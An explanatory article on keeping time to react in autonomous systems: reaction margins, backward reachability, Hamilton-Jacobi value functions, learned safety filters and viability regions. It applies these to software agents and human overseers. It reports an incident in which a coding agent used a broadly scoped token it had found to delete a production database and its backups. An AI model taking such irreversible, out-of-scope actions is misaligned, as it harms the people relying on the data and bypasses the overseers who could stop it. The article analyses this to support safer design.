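# Leaving time to react: how agents with long plans can avoid danger while correction is still possible

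## What it means to leave time to react

An autonomous system leaves time to react when it stays in situations where it, or a person overseeing it, can still correct a mistake before it does serious harm. A system can lose that chance before anything visibly goes wrong. For example, a lorry going too fast down a hill towards a closed level crossing may be undamaged, in its lane and under control, but unable to stop in time. Designers therefore have to decide how early a system should act against a danger. It can continue its task until the last moment when a correction would work, or it can give up some speed or convenience earlier to keep a safety margin. Engineers have studied this choice mostly in vehicles and robots, but it now matters in practice for software too, because companies let language models carry out long tasks with real permissions.

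### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, and from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as braking, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The *failure set* is the set of states the designer declares unacceptable, such as a collision or a deleted database.

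*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a failure but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. In the paper's example, two cars are heading for a pedestrian. One has not hit the pedestrian yet but would do so even if it braked at once, while the other still has room to slow down. A state is recoverable if at least one sequence of actions from it avoids failure, however odd or undesirable that sequence is, and whether or not the agent's policy would choose it.

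In Thomas and colleagues' setting, the engineer specifies which states are failures but not which are irrecoverable, because identifying the irrecoverable states requires knowing how the system moves. Roboticists call these "inevitable collision states". In *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024), an aircraft is in such a state if every path it could fly from there passes through forbidden space. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, computes the full set of these states.

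The *last safe moment* is the latest time at which a corrective action can start and still prevent failure. The *response time* runs from the first detectable sign of danger until a corrective action takes effect, so it covers noticing, deciding and any lag in the machinery. The *reaction margin* is the time left until the last safe moment, minus the response time, and if it is negative, correction comes too late.

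### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle 100 m ahead and can brake at 5 m/s². That is modest braking: GRVA's *UN R157* (2021), a proposal from the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, cites the same figure as the minimum for the service brakes of buses and heavier goods vehicles. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* covers v²/(2a) before it stops, here 400/10 = 40 m. It can therefore travel another 60 m at full speed, which takes 3 s, and the last safe moment is 3 s away. If the sensors, the software and the brakes together need 1 s, the reaction margin is 2 s. With *d* for the distance and *r* for the response time, the general formula is

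margin = d/v − v/(2a) − r

Speed enters twice, since a faster car reaches the obstacle sooner and also needs more room to stop. With the obstacle still at 100 m and the response time still at 1 s, the margin shrinks quickly:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to last safe moment | Reaction margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 9.0 s | 8.0 s |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 5.2 s | 4.2 s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 3.0 s | 2.0 s |
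| 25 m/s | 62.5 m | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 0.3 s | −0.7 s |

Raising the speed by a quarter, from 20 to 25 m/s, removes three quarters of the margin. At about 27 m/s the margin is zero.

The car at 30 m/s is more than three seconds from any impact, and nothing has gone wrong yet. Full braking at this instant would stop it with 10 m to spare, so its state is recoverable by the definition above. But the brakes take another second to engage, and by then the car will be 70 m from the obstacle and need 90 m to stop. With no delay, the state would be irrecoverable only above roughly 32 m/s, so between 30 and 32 m/s this car will crash even though an ideal driver could still stop in time.

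Traffic engineers have several measures of this kind. The most common is time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. It gives 5 s for the car at 20 m/s and does not account for braking. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to Hayward in 1972 and points out that it can be infinite in a critical situation. For example, it is infinite when one car follows two metres behind another at the same speed.

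"Time to brake", the time until braking has to start, comes closer to the last safe moment, but it covers only one manoeuvre. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines a broader measure, "time to react", as the longest an agent can wait and still avoid a collision using at least one manoeuvre from a list, such as braking, steering or accelerating hard. The last safe moment therefore depends on what the agent can do. A car with a free lane beside it may have longer to react than one without.

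### Acting at the last moment or keeping a margin

A *last-moment policy* pursues the task until danger is imminent, then takes strong corrective action. A *margin-keeping policy* avoids states with a small reaction margin, even when nothing is going wrong in them.

Road rules cover both last-moment action and keeping a margin. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), on emergency braking systems, describes last-moment action in two phases. The system first warns the driver of a possible collision, then commands braking of at least 4 m/s². UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping (copy on the legal database Lexploria) instead requires the system to adapt its speed to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front. If another car cuts in, the system has to restore the gap at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless an emergency requires it.

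*Behavior Identification and Prediction for a Probabilistic Risk Framework* (Gill, Pisu and colleagues, 2019) separates near-term from long-horizon risk by the human response time, given as one to two seconds. For risks within that time, the planner's priority is to avoid a collision, if necessary by breaking a traffic rule. For later risks, it has time to obey the rules and respond gently, for instance by slowing down or changing lanes for a car parked on the shoulder.

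An agent can also take precautions before it starts moving. *Anticipatory Thinking* (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent crosses a grid where the wind may blow it into sandpits. Digging itself out takes three actions, or one if it carries a grappling hook, and buying and packing the hook takes two. The method searches the finished plan for conditions that many steps rely on and few steps establish. Here that condition is the ability to move, which all eight steps need and which holds only because it held at the start. The method then looks for events that could remove this ability, finds the wind, and adds buying the hook to the start of the plan. The hook saves two actions per fall, so buying it saves actions overall if the agent should expect more than one fall, but wastes two actions if there is no wind.

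An agent that waits is not necessarily careless, because acting early has drawbacks. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes household hazards, such as a running tap or a stove left on, that an agent has to deal with before its task ends, although doing so at once may disrupt what it is doing.

### Why the two policies differ in practice

With a perfect model and instantaneous action, both policies would be equally safe. From any state that is neither a failure nor irrecoverable, at least one action leads to another such state, since otherwise the state would be irrecoverable. An agent that knows exactly where the boundary lies can go up to it, take the saving action there, and do the same whenever it returns. The car in the example drives at 20 m/s until it is 40 m from the obstacle, then brakes fully and stops just short of it. A car that starts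 slowing at 100 m also stops, but loses some time.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) starts from the same result for safety filters, which override an agent's ordinary controller when its action would endanger future safety. A filter that intervenes only at the boundary guarantees safety if it can switch control instantaneously. It also lets the agent pursue its task for longer than an earlier filter would, so in this ideal setting there is a case for waiting. But delay, model error and uncertainty undermine the safety guarantee.

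Delay is the simplest. With a response time of 1 s, a car that waits for the 40 m mark only begins to slow at 20 m and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. If the delay is known and constant, triggering at 60 m makes the last-moment policy as safe as before. Borquez applies a similar fix to controllers that update at fixed intervals, since a robot can move from a safe state into a doomed one between updates. The method computes the furthest the robot could move towards the doomed states in one interval and moves the trigger out accordingly. The simulations assume an exact model and perfect knowledge of the state, which isolates the effect of delay.

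Outside a simulation the model is never exact. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², so stopping takes 50 m. The corrected trigger at 60 m leaves 40 m after the one-second delay, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. A car that keeps its 2 s margin and responds at 100 m stops with 30 m to spare. But model error can also hurt the early policy, because acting early means predicting further ahead. As Thomas and colleagues note, errors compound when a model's predictions become its next inputs. A car that keeps a margin may therefore brake for things that would never have been in its way.

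Even a correct model leaves uncertainty. For a pedestrian at the kerb, it can give only a probability that she will step out, and Gill and colleagues regard the intentions of other drivers as the key uncertainty over long horizons. The response time can vary too. If it is 1 s nine times out of ten and 2.5 s the tenth time, the average is 1.15 s, and a trigger that allows only for the average fails one time in ten. A car that starts responding 3 s before the last safe moment stops in time on all ten occasions.

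### When the agent is a program

The same terms apply to a language-model agent, which runs commands, edits files and calls online services over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Its state consists of files, settings, permissions and messages already sent. Distance and speed no longer determine the margin, and the harmful step may depend on one that the agent or somebody else took long before.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sketches a scenario of this sort. An agent sets up a lighting tool for the Unity game engine that works with version R580 of a graphics driver. Later, to train a model, an unrelated job, it plans to install version R590. The update looks routine, but it would disable a component that the lighting tool needs. A guard that judges only what has already happened can't flag the problem until the lighting tool breaks. A guard that connects the planned update with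 the earlier set-up can block the installation beforehand, when blocking it causes little disruption.

The other change is that the corrector may be a person, who may need hours to notice a problem, understand it and step in. An incident in April 2026 shows how much faster an agent can act. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays the account of the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a problem during a routine task in the firm's test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the firm's systems. The volume held the production database. A single request deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, and the founder then spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and calendars.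 Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that the tool was widely adopted and the model well regarded, so advice to use a better one would be of little help.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side of the story and reports that the agent had earlier found a long-lived access token on the user's machine. The token carried the broadest permissions Railway offers, because the set-up process did not make it obvious which level to pick. Creating the token did no immediate harm, but from then on one mistaken command could delete the production volume, and nobody could have noticed, understood and cancelled that command in nine seconds. The reaction margin for human correction was therefore negative before the agent had done anything wrong.

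The same deletion made through Railway's dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through its programming interface now have the same window. If failure means permanently losing the data, this change moves the last safe moment from the instant of the request to two days later. A person who takes five hours to respond then has a margin of 43 hours, even if the agent is no more careful than before. Abdelwahab also reports that Railway has since recovered the PocketOS database, so the data was still recoverable after the deletion, though not by any means available to the founder.

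The idea of a state from which no control can prevent failure comes from control theory, as do the methods for computing such states. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning applied the idea to agents that learn. Thomas and colleagues credit Hans and colleagues with similar definitions in 2008, and cite Amodei and colleagues, who listed safe exploration among the problems of AI safety in 2016. The concern about slow overseers, now a theme of writing on AI alignment, goes back at least to January 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Time* magazine that people act so slowly that their control over machines may be ineffective, and that their criticism may take effect only long after it was relevant.

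## Finding the states from which failure can no longer be avoided

*Backward reachability* finds a system's irrecoverable states by starting from the failure set and working backwards in time:

1. Start with a set that contains only the failure states.
2. Look at every state outside the set. If all the actions available there lead into the set, add the state.
3. Repeat step 2 with the enlarged set until a pass adds nothing.

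Every state that the procedure adds is irrecoverable, and every state left over is recoverable.

### A cliff on a grid

Suppose an agent moves along a line of cells towards a cliff. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves at the new speed. It fails if its distance from the cliff reaches 0 or less. Its top speed is 4, and a negative speed means it is backing away. For example, if an agent at distance 5 with speed 3 brakes, it slows to speed 2, moves two cells and ends at distance 3.

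Braking always leaves the agent further from the cliff and slower than the other two actions would. If braking leads into the set, the other two actions do too, so it is enough to check braking.

The first pass adds the states from which the agent goes over the edge at the next step even if it brakes. At speed 2, a braking agent still moves one cell, so distance 1 is irrecoverable. At speed 3, distances 1 and 2 are irrecoverable, and at speed 4, distances 1 to 3 are.

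The second pass adds distance 3 at speed 3, because braking there leads to distance 1 at speed 2, which the first pass added. It also adds distances 4 and 5 at speed 4, because braking there leads to distances 1 and 2 at speed 3.

The third pass adds only distance 6 at speed 4. Braking there leads to distance 3 at speed 3, which the second pass added. A fourth pass adds nothing. From distance 7 at speed 4, the agent can brake through distances 4 and 2 and stop one cell from the edge.

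The table gives the pass that adds each state, with a dash for recoverable states.

| Speed | Distance 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |

The number in each cell is also how many steps the agent has left before it falls if it brakes as hard as it can. The failure set and the states added in the first *k* passes therefore make up the *backward reachable tube* for *k* steps, which is the set of states from which the agent will fail within *k* steps whatever it does. Distance 6 at speed 4 is outside the two-step tube, so an analysis that stopped after two steps would wrongly count it as safe.

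### The value function

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can check its states one by one. Control theorists instead describe the tube with a function. They first choose a *signed distance* ℓ(x), which is positive when state x is outside the failure set, zero on its edge and negative inside. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) uses ℓ = 3 − |e| for a racing car, where e is the car's distance from the centre line in metres, so the car fails when it leaves the six-metre-wide track.

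The *value function* V(x, t) is the smallest signed distance that the system, starting from state x at time t, will reach by the end of the horizon T if the agent acts to make that smallest distance as large as possible. The tube consists of the states where V is zero or less. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this step as turning a game with a yes-or-no outcome into a game with a score, which standard methods can solve.

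On the grid, braking from speed v covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 cells, so for positive speeds the value at distance d from the edge is d − v(v−1)/2. At speed 4, the value is 1 at distance 7, 0 at distance 6, and −3 at distance 3, where the agent goes three cells past the edge even if it brakes as hard as it can.

The value records the worst distance along the trajectory because a system can enter the failure set and leave it again. In the model, an agent that went over the cliff and reversed would end at a positive distance. *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (2020) describes the remedy as "freezing" a trajectory once it enters the failure set. The tube then covers failure at any time up to the horizon, whereas a backward reachable *set* covers only failure at the horizon itself.

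Wind, other drivers and errors in the model can move the state too, not just the agent's actions. The method treats them together as a *disturbance* with known limits and assumes the worst case within those limits. Suppose wind can push the agent on the grid up to one extra cell towards the cliff at each step. Braking from speed v can now take v(v+1)/2 cells before the agent is backing away fast enough to offset the wind. The irrecoverable distances become 1 at speed 1, 1 to 3 at speed 2, 1 to 6 at speed 3 and 1 to 10 at speed 4, which raises the number of irrecoverable states from ten to twenty.

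Mathematically, this is a game between the agent and the disturbance, in which the disturbance may respond to the agent's present action but not to its future ones. The game allows this response because a guarantee has to cover the worst possible wind for any action the agent picks. As Bansal and colleagues explain, it does not mean that the wind really reacts to the controls.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality

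In continuous time the value function solves an equation that Borquez uses in this form:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

H(x, ∇V) = max over actions u, min over disturbances d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The dynamics f give the rate at which each state variable changes under action u and disturbance d. The gradient ∇V lists how much the value changes per unit change in each state variable. Their dot product is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves. The *Hamiltonian* H is that rate when the agent takes its best action and the disturbance is the worst one for that action. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which the value changes solely because less time is left.

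The smaller of the two terms in braces must be zero, so neither term can be negative. The term ℓ − V cannot be negative because the smallest distance over a period that includes the present cannot exceed the present distance. It is zero when the distance is smallest now, for example when a car is already driving away from the obstacle. Otherwise the smallest distance is still to come, and ∂V/∂t + H must be zero, which means the value stays constant while both players play their best.

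The condition at time T is the starting point of the calculation. With no time left, the worst distance is the present one, and a solver works backwards from there. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use the version for discrete steps:

V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over d, of V(next state, k+1) }

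One application of this rule corresponds to one pass over the grid.

We can check the equation by hand using the car from the first section, which is 100 m from an obstacle, drives at 20 m/s and can brake at a = 5 m/s². With no disturbance and a long horizon, the value is d − v²/(2a), here 100 − 40 = 60 m. It rises by 1 m per metre of distance and falls by v/a = 4 m per m/s of speed. Under full braking, the distance shrinks at 20 m/s, which lowers the value at the same rate, and the speed falls at 5 m/s², which raises the value at 4 × 5 = 20 m/s. The two effects cancel, so H is zero, as the equation requires. If the car does not brake, the value falls at 20 m/s and reaches zero after 3 s, the last safe moment found earlier.

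The same calculation gives the safe action, which is the one that attains the maximum in H. For the car, the value falls as speed increases, so the safe action is full braking, which reduces speed fastest. More generally, *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting controller as one that steers the system as far from failure as it can. The paper adds that such controllers tend to jump between extreme actions, which makes the motion jerky. A safety filter can use the value to decide when to apply the safe action.

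### The viability kernel

Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed, looks for the states from which failure can still be avoided. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) defines the *viability kernel* of a set of acceptable states as all starting states from which some sequence of controls keeps the system in that set forever. On the windless grid, the kernel is every state at a positive distance except the ten irrecoverable ones.

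With no disturbance and an unlimited horizon, every state is in either the backward reachable tube or the viability kernel, so Bansal and colleagues describe the kernel as the complement of the reachable set. With a finite horizon, some states outside the tube can still lead to failure later, such as distance 6 at speed 4 in the two-step analysis. In practice the tube often stops growing as the horizon lengthens, and in Borquez's simulation of a small robot it stopped at one second. A disturbance shrinks the safe region because the agent then needs a way of responding that works against every possible disturbance.

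Kittel and colleagues also define the *capture basin* of a target as the set of states from which some control brings the agent to the target in finite time without leaving the acceptable set. If the agent can stay in the target for ever, the whole basin lies inside the viability kernel. To show that a state is viable, it is therefore enough to find one acceptable route from it to such a target. On the grid, any state at a positive distance can serve as the target, because the agent can stand still there.

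Kittel and colleagues study a model of the world economy and climate with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Acceptable states have carbon below one limit and output above another. The algorithm they use, due to Saint-Pierre, divides the state space into finitely many pieces, which fails if output can grow without bound. They solve this by replacing each variable x with x/(m + x), which maps all values from zero to infinity into the range from 0 to 1 and gives the best resolution near the chosen value m.

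### What the method requires

The first limit is computing power, because each additional state variable multiplies the number of grid points. Borquez's robot has three variables, two for position and one for heading, and its grid of 101 × 281 × 181 has about 5.1 million points. With 100 points per variable, six variables need 10¹² points, and a drone model with 13 variables needs 10²⁶. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), this exponential growth is why classical solvers handle only systems with few variables.

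Some systems can be split into smaller parts that a solver can handle separately. Bansal and colleagues review results of this kind for drone models with 6 and 10 variables. Other methods treat some of the variables as disturbances, which reduces the computation but makes the tube larger than necessary.

The dynamics must also be known, since f appears in the equation. On the wet road from the first section, a tube computed for dry-road braking starts ten metres too close to the obstacle, and within those ten metres the computed value is positive although the car is bound to crash. The designer can allow for this by including a disturbance that reduces braking by up to 1 m/s², but the tube is then larger than necessary on a dry road.

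Finally, someone has to specify the failure set, and more computing power does not help if they leave something out. The calculation for the racing car counts only leaving the track as failure, so a stalled car on the track would not affect the value.

### Learned value functions and the guarantee they give up

DeepReach, a method from 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training picks states at random and adjusts the network until the left-hand side of the variational inequality, the *residual*, is close to zero at those states. The amount of computation then depends on how complicated the value function is rather than on the resolution of a grid. Borquez and colleagues used DeepReach for a rocket landing with six variables, too many for a grid, and trained the network in about two hours on one graphics card.

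A learned value function can't establish with certainty which side of the boundary a state is on. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that such a function is exact only if the residual is zero everywhere, which never happens in practice. An error that makes the value too low only enlarges the unsafe set, but one that makes it too high can label an irrecoverable state as safe. DeepReach's training penalises both errors equally.

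ConDR changes the training so that the network's errors are mostly the harmless kind, in which a safe state is labelled unsafe. The network can only subtract from the signed distance ℓ, so its value never exceeds ℓ, and the training aims for a residual below zero by a small margin ε. Givens and colleagues tested it on a pursuit between two aircraft, in which the controller flies the evader and the pursuer is the disturbance. Although the problem has six variables, the exact answer can be computed because only the aircraft's relative position and heading matter. DeepReach labelled 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, while ConDR labelled 0.06% of them as safe. The figure for MADR, a 2025 method that adds simulated trajectories to the training, was 2.0%. In exchange, ConDR labelled 0.65% of the safe states as unsafe, about twice DeepReach's share.

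They then used each learned function as a safety filter, starting each run only from a state that the exact solution confirmed as safe. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Aircraft test | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, simple pursuer | 17.8 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 variables, learned pursuer | 21.5 | 4.0 | 17.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 variables, simple pursuer | 14.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
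| 6 variables, learned pursuer | 16.0 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

With an exact value function and instant switching, the filtered runs would have no collisions. Some of the collisions may come from updating the controls at intervals, which the comparison can't rule out because it has no filter based on the exact solution. Even so, a collision in 7.8% of runs from states known to be safe falls far short of the original guarantee.

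A more cautious filter is not necessarily safer. When Givens and colleagues removed the parts of the training that keep the unsafe set from growing too large, the network labelled every state unsafe, and 35% of runs ended in a collision, about twice the rate without a filter. This is probably because the filter takes its evasive action from the gradient of the value function, which gives poor directions when the function is wrong everywhere.

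ConDR has a theorem guaranteeing that the exact solution of its shifted equation never exceeds the true value and falls short of it by at most ε times the remaining horizon. The theorem doesn't cover the trained networks, which violated the required inequalities at 1% to 3% of sampled states. Enlarging the unsafe set, using a bound estimated from 200,000 samples, can correct for this. With 99.9% confidence, the bound holds on 99% of the sampled distribution, but a full guarantee would need it to hold everywhere.

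The margin also gives some protection against errors in the model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed, collision rates stayed level until the relative change in speed was about as large as ε, then rose. In the main aircraft tests, ε was 0.02, or a speed error of about 2%. Larger margins protected against larger errors, but the overlap between the learned and true tubes fell roughly in proportion.

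The boundary also occupies very little of the state space, so random sampling rarely hits it. Dallas and colleagues therefore generate trajectories that touch the edge of the failure set without crossing it, computing them backwards from the point of contact. In the braking example, the car stops exactly at the obstacle, and tracing this trajectory backwards gives the whole boundary d = v²/(2a). Adding these trajectories to DeepReach's training data made learning faster and reduced failures.

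Other researchers use reinforcement learning, which scales well but does not fit the problem directly, as *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) discusses. Its training is most reliable when each update brings any two guesses at the value closer together by a fixed factor, so that there is only one answer to converge on. The reachability update lacks this property. The usual fix is to discount the future, but this changes the value that the network learns. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain the property without discounting, by using separate step sizes Δt for time and Δs for movement through the state space:

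V(x, t) = min{ ℓ(x), (1−β) V(x, t+Δt) + β max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δs, t) }, with β = Δt/(Δt + Δs)

Since β is less than 1, repeated updates converge, and Lee and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true value as both steps shrink. A neural network carries out the updates only approximately. If its fitting error is at most q and its error in choosing actions is at most p, the standard bound on the resulting error is (p + 2βq)/(1−β)². The bound is 4p + 4q when the steps are equal, but 100p + 180q when Δs is nine times smaller than Δt. Shrinking Δs alone therefore makes the exact scheme more accurate but loosens the bound on the network's error.

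Their tests also show that a method can score well overall and still get the boundary wrong. On a system with 40 variables, a 2025 version of DeepReach that learns partly from simulated trajectories had the best scores, and only 0.25% of the states it labelled safe went on to fail. Yet its boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72% of the two-dimensional slices that Lee and colleagues compared with the known solution. Contract2Reach got 27% of the slices wrong, although 3.04% of the states it labelled safe failed. The errors in these slices barely affected the scores because the slices make up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space, but an agent that spends its time in one of them would still get wrong answers.

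Feng and colleagues tested systems with up to 80 variables and also checked statistically how much of each learned safe set they could verify. A region counted as verified if they had very high confidence that its failure rate was at most 1%. In one task, a drone described by 13 variables had to fly through a gate from random starting states, most of which were already irrecoverable. A reinforcement-learning baseline labelled 68% of the state space safe, but none of that region could be verified, and the baseline's policy never succeeded. Feng and colleagues' network labelled 3.73% safe, and they verified a region covering 3.65%. In another test, two cars had to pass each other in a narrow gap. All the starting states of interest passed verification, even though 286 of 100,000 simulated runs from them failed.

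In the same work, Feng and colleagues relaxed the requirement to know the dynamics. They trained a network on overhead images of a racing track, with more than 16,000 input values, using a simulator instead of equations for how the images change. The filtered car had no collisions in 50 simulated trials, on familiar or new tracks, while the unfiltered controller collided in about half of its runs. This is encouraging, but a system that crashed in 6% of runs would still complete 50 trials without a collision about one time in twenty.

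## States that stay safe by themselves and states that need constant steering

A state is in the viability kernel if some sequence of actions avoids failure forever, but it may still need constant steering to stay safe. A car stopped on level ground and a car held on a steep street by the driver's foot on the brake are both in the kernel, since each can avoid a crash forever. If both drivers faint, only the second car rolls away. An overseer who knows only that failure is still avoidable therefore can't tell whether it is safe to look away.

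Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, separate these cases in a framework built with the climate and the world economy in mind. It distinguishes the *default dynamics*, how the system moves if nobody intervenes, from *management*, everything people can do to change its course. They compare the system to a boat that drifts with the current unless its crew rows. The framework also divides all states into a desirable set X⁺ and an undesirable set, which is the failure set. The system may be able to leave the failure set after entering it, unlike a car that has crashed.

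*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017) restates the definitions in terms of viability kernels (Viab) and capture basins (Capt), so that a computer can find the regions. In the table, X is the set of all states, and the word after the semicolon gives the allowed controls.

| Region | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter, S | Viab(X⁺; default) | The system stays acceptable forever with no steering. |
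| Manageable region, M | Viab(X⁺; all) | It can stay acceptable forever, if necessary with steering. |
| Upstream, U | Capt(S; all) | It can reach a shelter by some route. |
| Glade, G | Capt(S; all) by routes inside X⁺, minus S | It can reach a shelter without leaving the acceptable states. |
| Lake, L | (U ∩ M) − S − G | It can stay acceptable forever or reach a shelter, but the way to the shelter leads through undesirable states. |
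| Backwater, W | M − U | It can stay acceptable forever, but only with steering, and no shelter is within reach. |
| Trench, Θ | X − Capt(X⁺; all) | It can never become acceptable again. |

The manageable region is the viability kernel of the previous section, and it consists of the shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters. Acceptable states outside it are irrecoverable, but the framework still classifies them by what can happen after the failure. The system can later reach a shelter from some but ends in a trench from others. In *eddies*, it can repeatedly return to acceptable states but never stay in them.

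Heitzig and colleagues illustrate several regions with a fairground ride shaped like a pendulum. An engine can push it in one direction only, and riders get sick if its speed exceeds 0.5 in the model's units. A free swing of up to about 29° on either side stays below that speed, so those states form the shelter. With the engine running constantly, the ride can hang still at about 37°. If the engine fails there, the ride swings down and reaches 0.63. An operator who switches the engine on and off can lower it gently into the shelter, so this position is in a glade.

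The most exciting position is almost upright, in a region called a lake, where short bursts of the engine can keep the ride balanced for as long as the engine works. To get from there to the shelter, the ride has to swing down, and it reaches about twice the speed limit even with the engine braking as hard as possible.

### The lake dilemma

Heitzig and colleagues describe a *lake dilemma*, in which people can either pass through undesirable states to reach lasting safety or stay in acceptable states that need steering forever. They also model two plants that compete for the same land, where total cover should stay above 65%. At the usual harvest rate, the less productive plant settles at 52%, but a quota that halves the harvest keeps it at 79%. The more productive plant would reach 79% without a quota, but switching to it takes the land through a period when both plants are sparse, because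 each changes the soil to suit itself.

In some lakes, people can put off choosing between the two options indefinitely. Kittel and colleagues define the *time-unlimited* part of a lake as Viab(L; all), the states from which steering can keep the system in the lake forever. The rest of the lake is *time-limited*. There the system will leave the lake whatever anyone does, and people who have not chosen by then lose one of the options. This is the *pressing lake dilemma*.

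Whether it is better to keep steering or to cross the undesirable states depends on how reliable the steering is and how much harm the crossing does, which the formulas do not measure. Heitzig and colleagues give solar geoengineering as an example of unreliable steering, because an interruption could bring very rapid and catastrophic climate change. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) shows how a model can understate the harm of crossing. In a simple model of the carbon cycle, plants and soils can lose almost all their carbon and later recover. Human civilisation would have collapsed in the meantime, and the equations would no longer describe the world. If the undesirable states include anything like this collapse, crossing them is not a real option, and a lake is no better than a backwater.

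Whoever chooses to keep steering also passes the job on to their successors. *A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System* (Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges, 2018) describes a related dilemma about climate change, in which each generation must choose between two options.

### When the overseer is absent or late

Suppose a software agent looks after a company's web server, a person has to approve any repair, and an outage counts as failure. If the server keeps running without attention, it is in a shelter, and that person can go on holiday.

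Now suppose the server has a fault that will crash it unless someone restarts part of it every night. If a patch can fix the fault without an outage, the server is in a glade. It needs the overseer only until the patch is installed, so the agent should ask for approval while the overseer is available and leave other work for later.

Suppose a server needs nightly restarts to keep running, and a patch would end that need but requires an hour's outage to install. The server is then in a "lake", a state where people must either keep intervening or accept a temporary failure to reach a state that stays safe by itself. An agent that installs the patch without asking causes that failure, while one that never mentions the patch commits people to the nightly restarts. The agent should put the choice to the overseer early, especially if the patch will be available for only a month.

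If there is no patch, the server is in a backwater, where it stays safe only if the overseer keeps restarting it. Even a reliable overseer will eventually miss a restart. If the chance of a miss is 1% a week, the chance of missing none is 59% over a year and 7% over five years. If the only copy of the server's data is gone, the system is in a trench, and the overseer can't restore the data no matter when they arrive.

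The agent could do the restarts itself, so an absent overseer would be less of a problem. But then people could not switch the agent off without causing an outage. An agent that keeps a system in a lake or a backwater makes itself hard to remove, even if it does not aim to.

### A model of carbon, output and renewable energy

Kittel and colleagues applied the definitions to the climate and economy model from the previous section. With A for the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level (in gigatonnes), Y for yearly economic output, K for knowledge of renewable energy (measured by past production in gigajoules) and time in years, its equations are:

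dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (β − θA) Y

dK/dt = R − K/50

Fossil fuels cause emissions E, and oceans, plants and soils remove a fiftieth of the excess carbon A each year. Output grows at a basic rate β of 3%, minus climate damage θA. Producing renewable energy R adds to knowledge K, which fades over about a working lifetime. Energy use is proportional to output, and renewables supply a share K²/(K² + σ²) of it, where σ is the level of knowledge at which they cost the same as fossil fuels.

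A state is desirable if excess carbon is at most 345 gigatonnes, or about 450 parts per million of CO₂ in the air, and output is at least $40 trillion, its level in 2000. The two management options are *low growth*, which halves β to 1.5%, and *energy transition*, which halves the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels by reducing σ.

Without management, the model settles into one of two states. In the green state, renewables take over, excess carbon falls to zero and output grows without limit. In the fossil state, renewables die out and climate damage stops growth, leaving output at $48 trillion and excess carbon at 350 gigatonnes, just over the limit.

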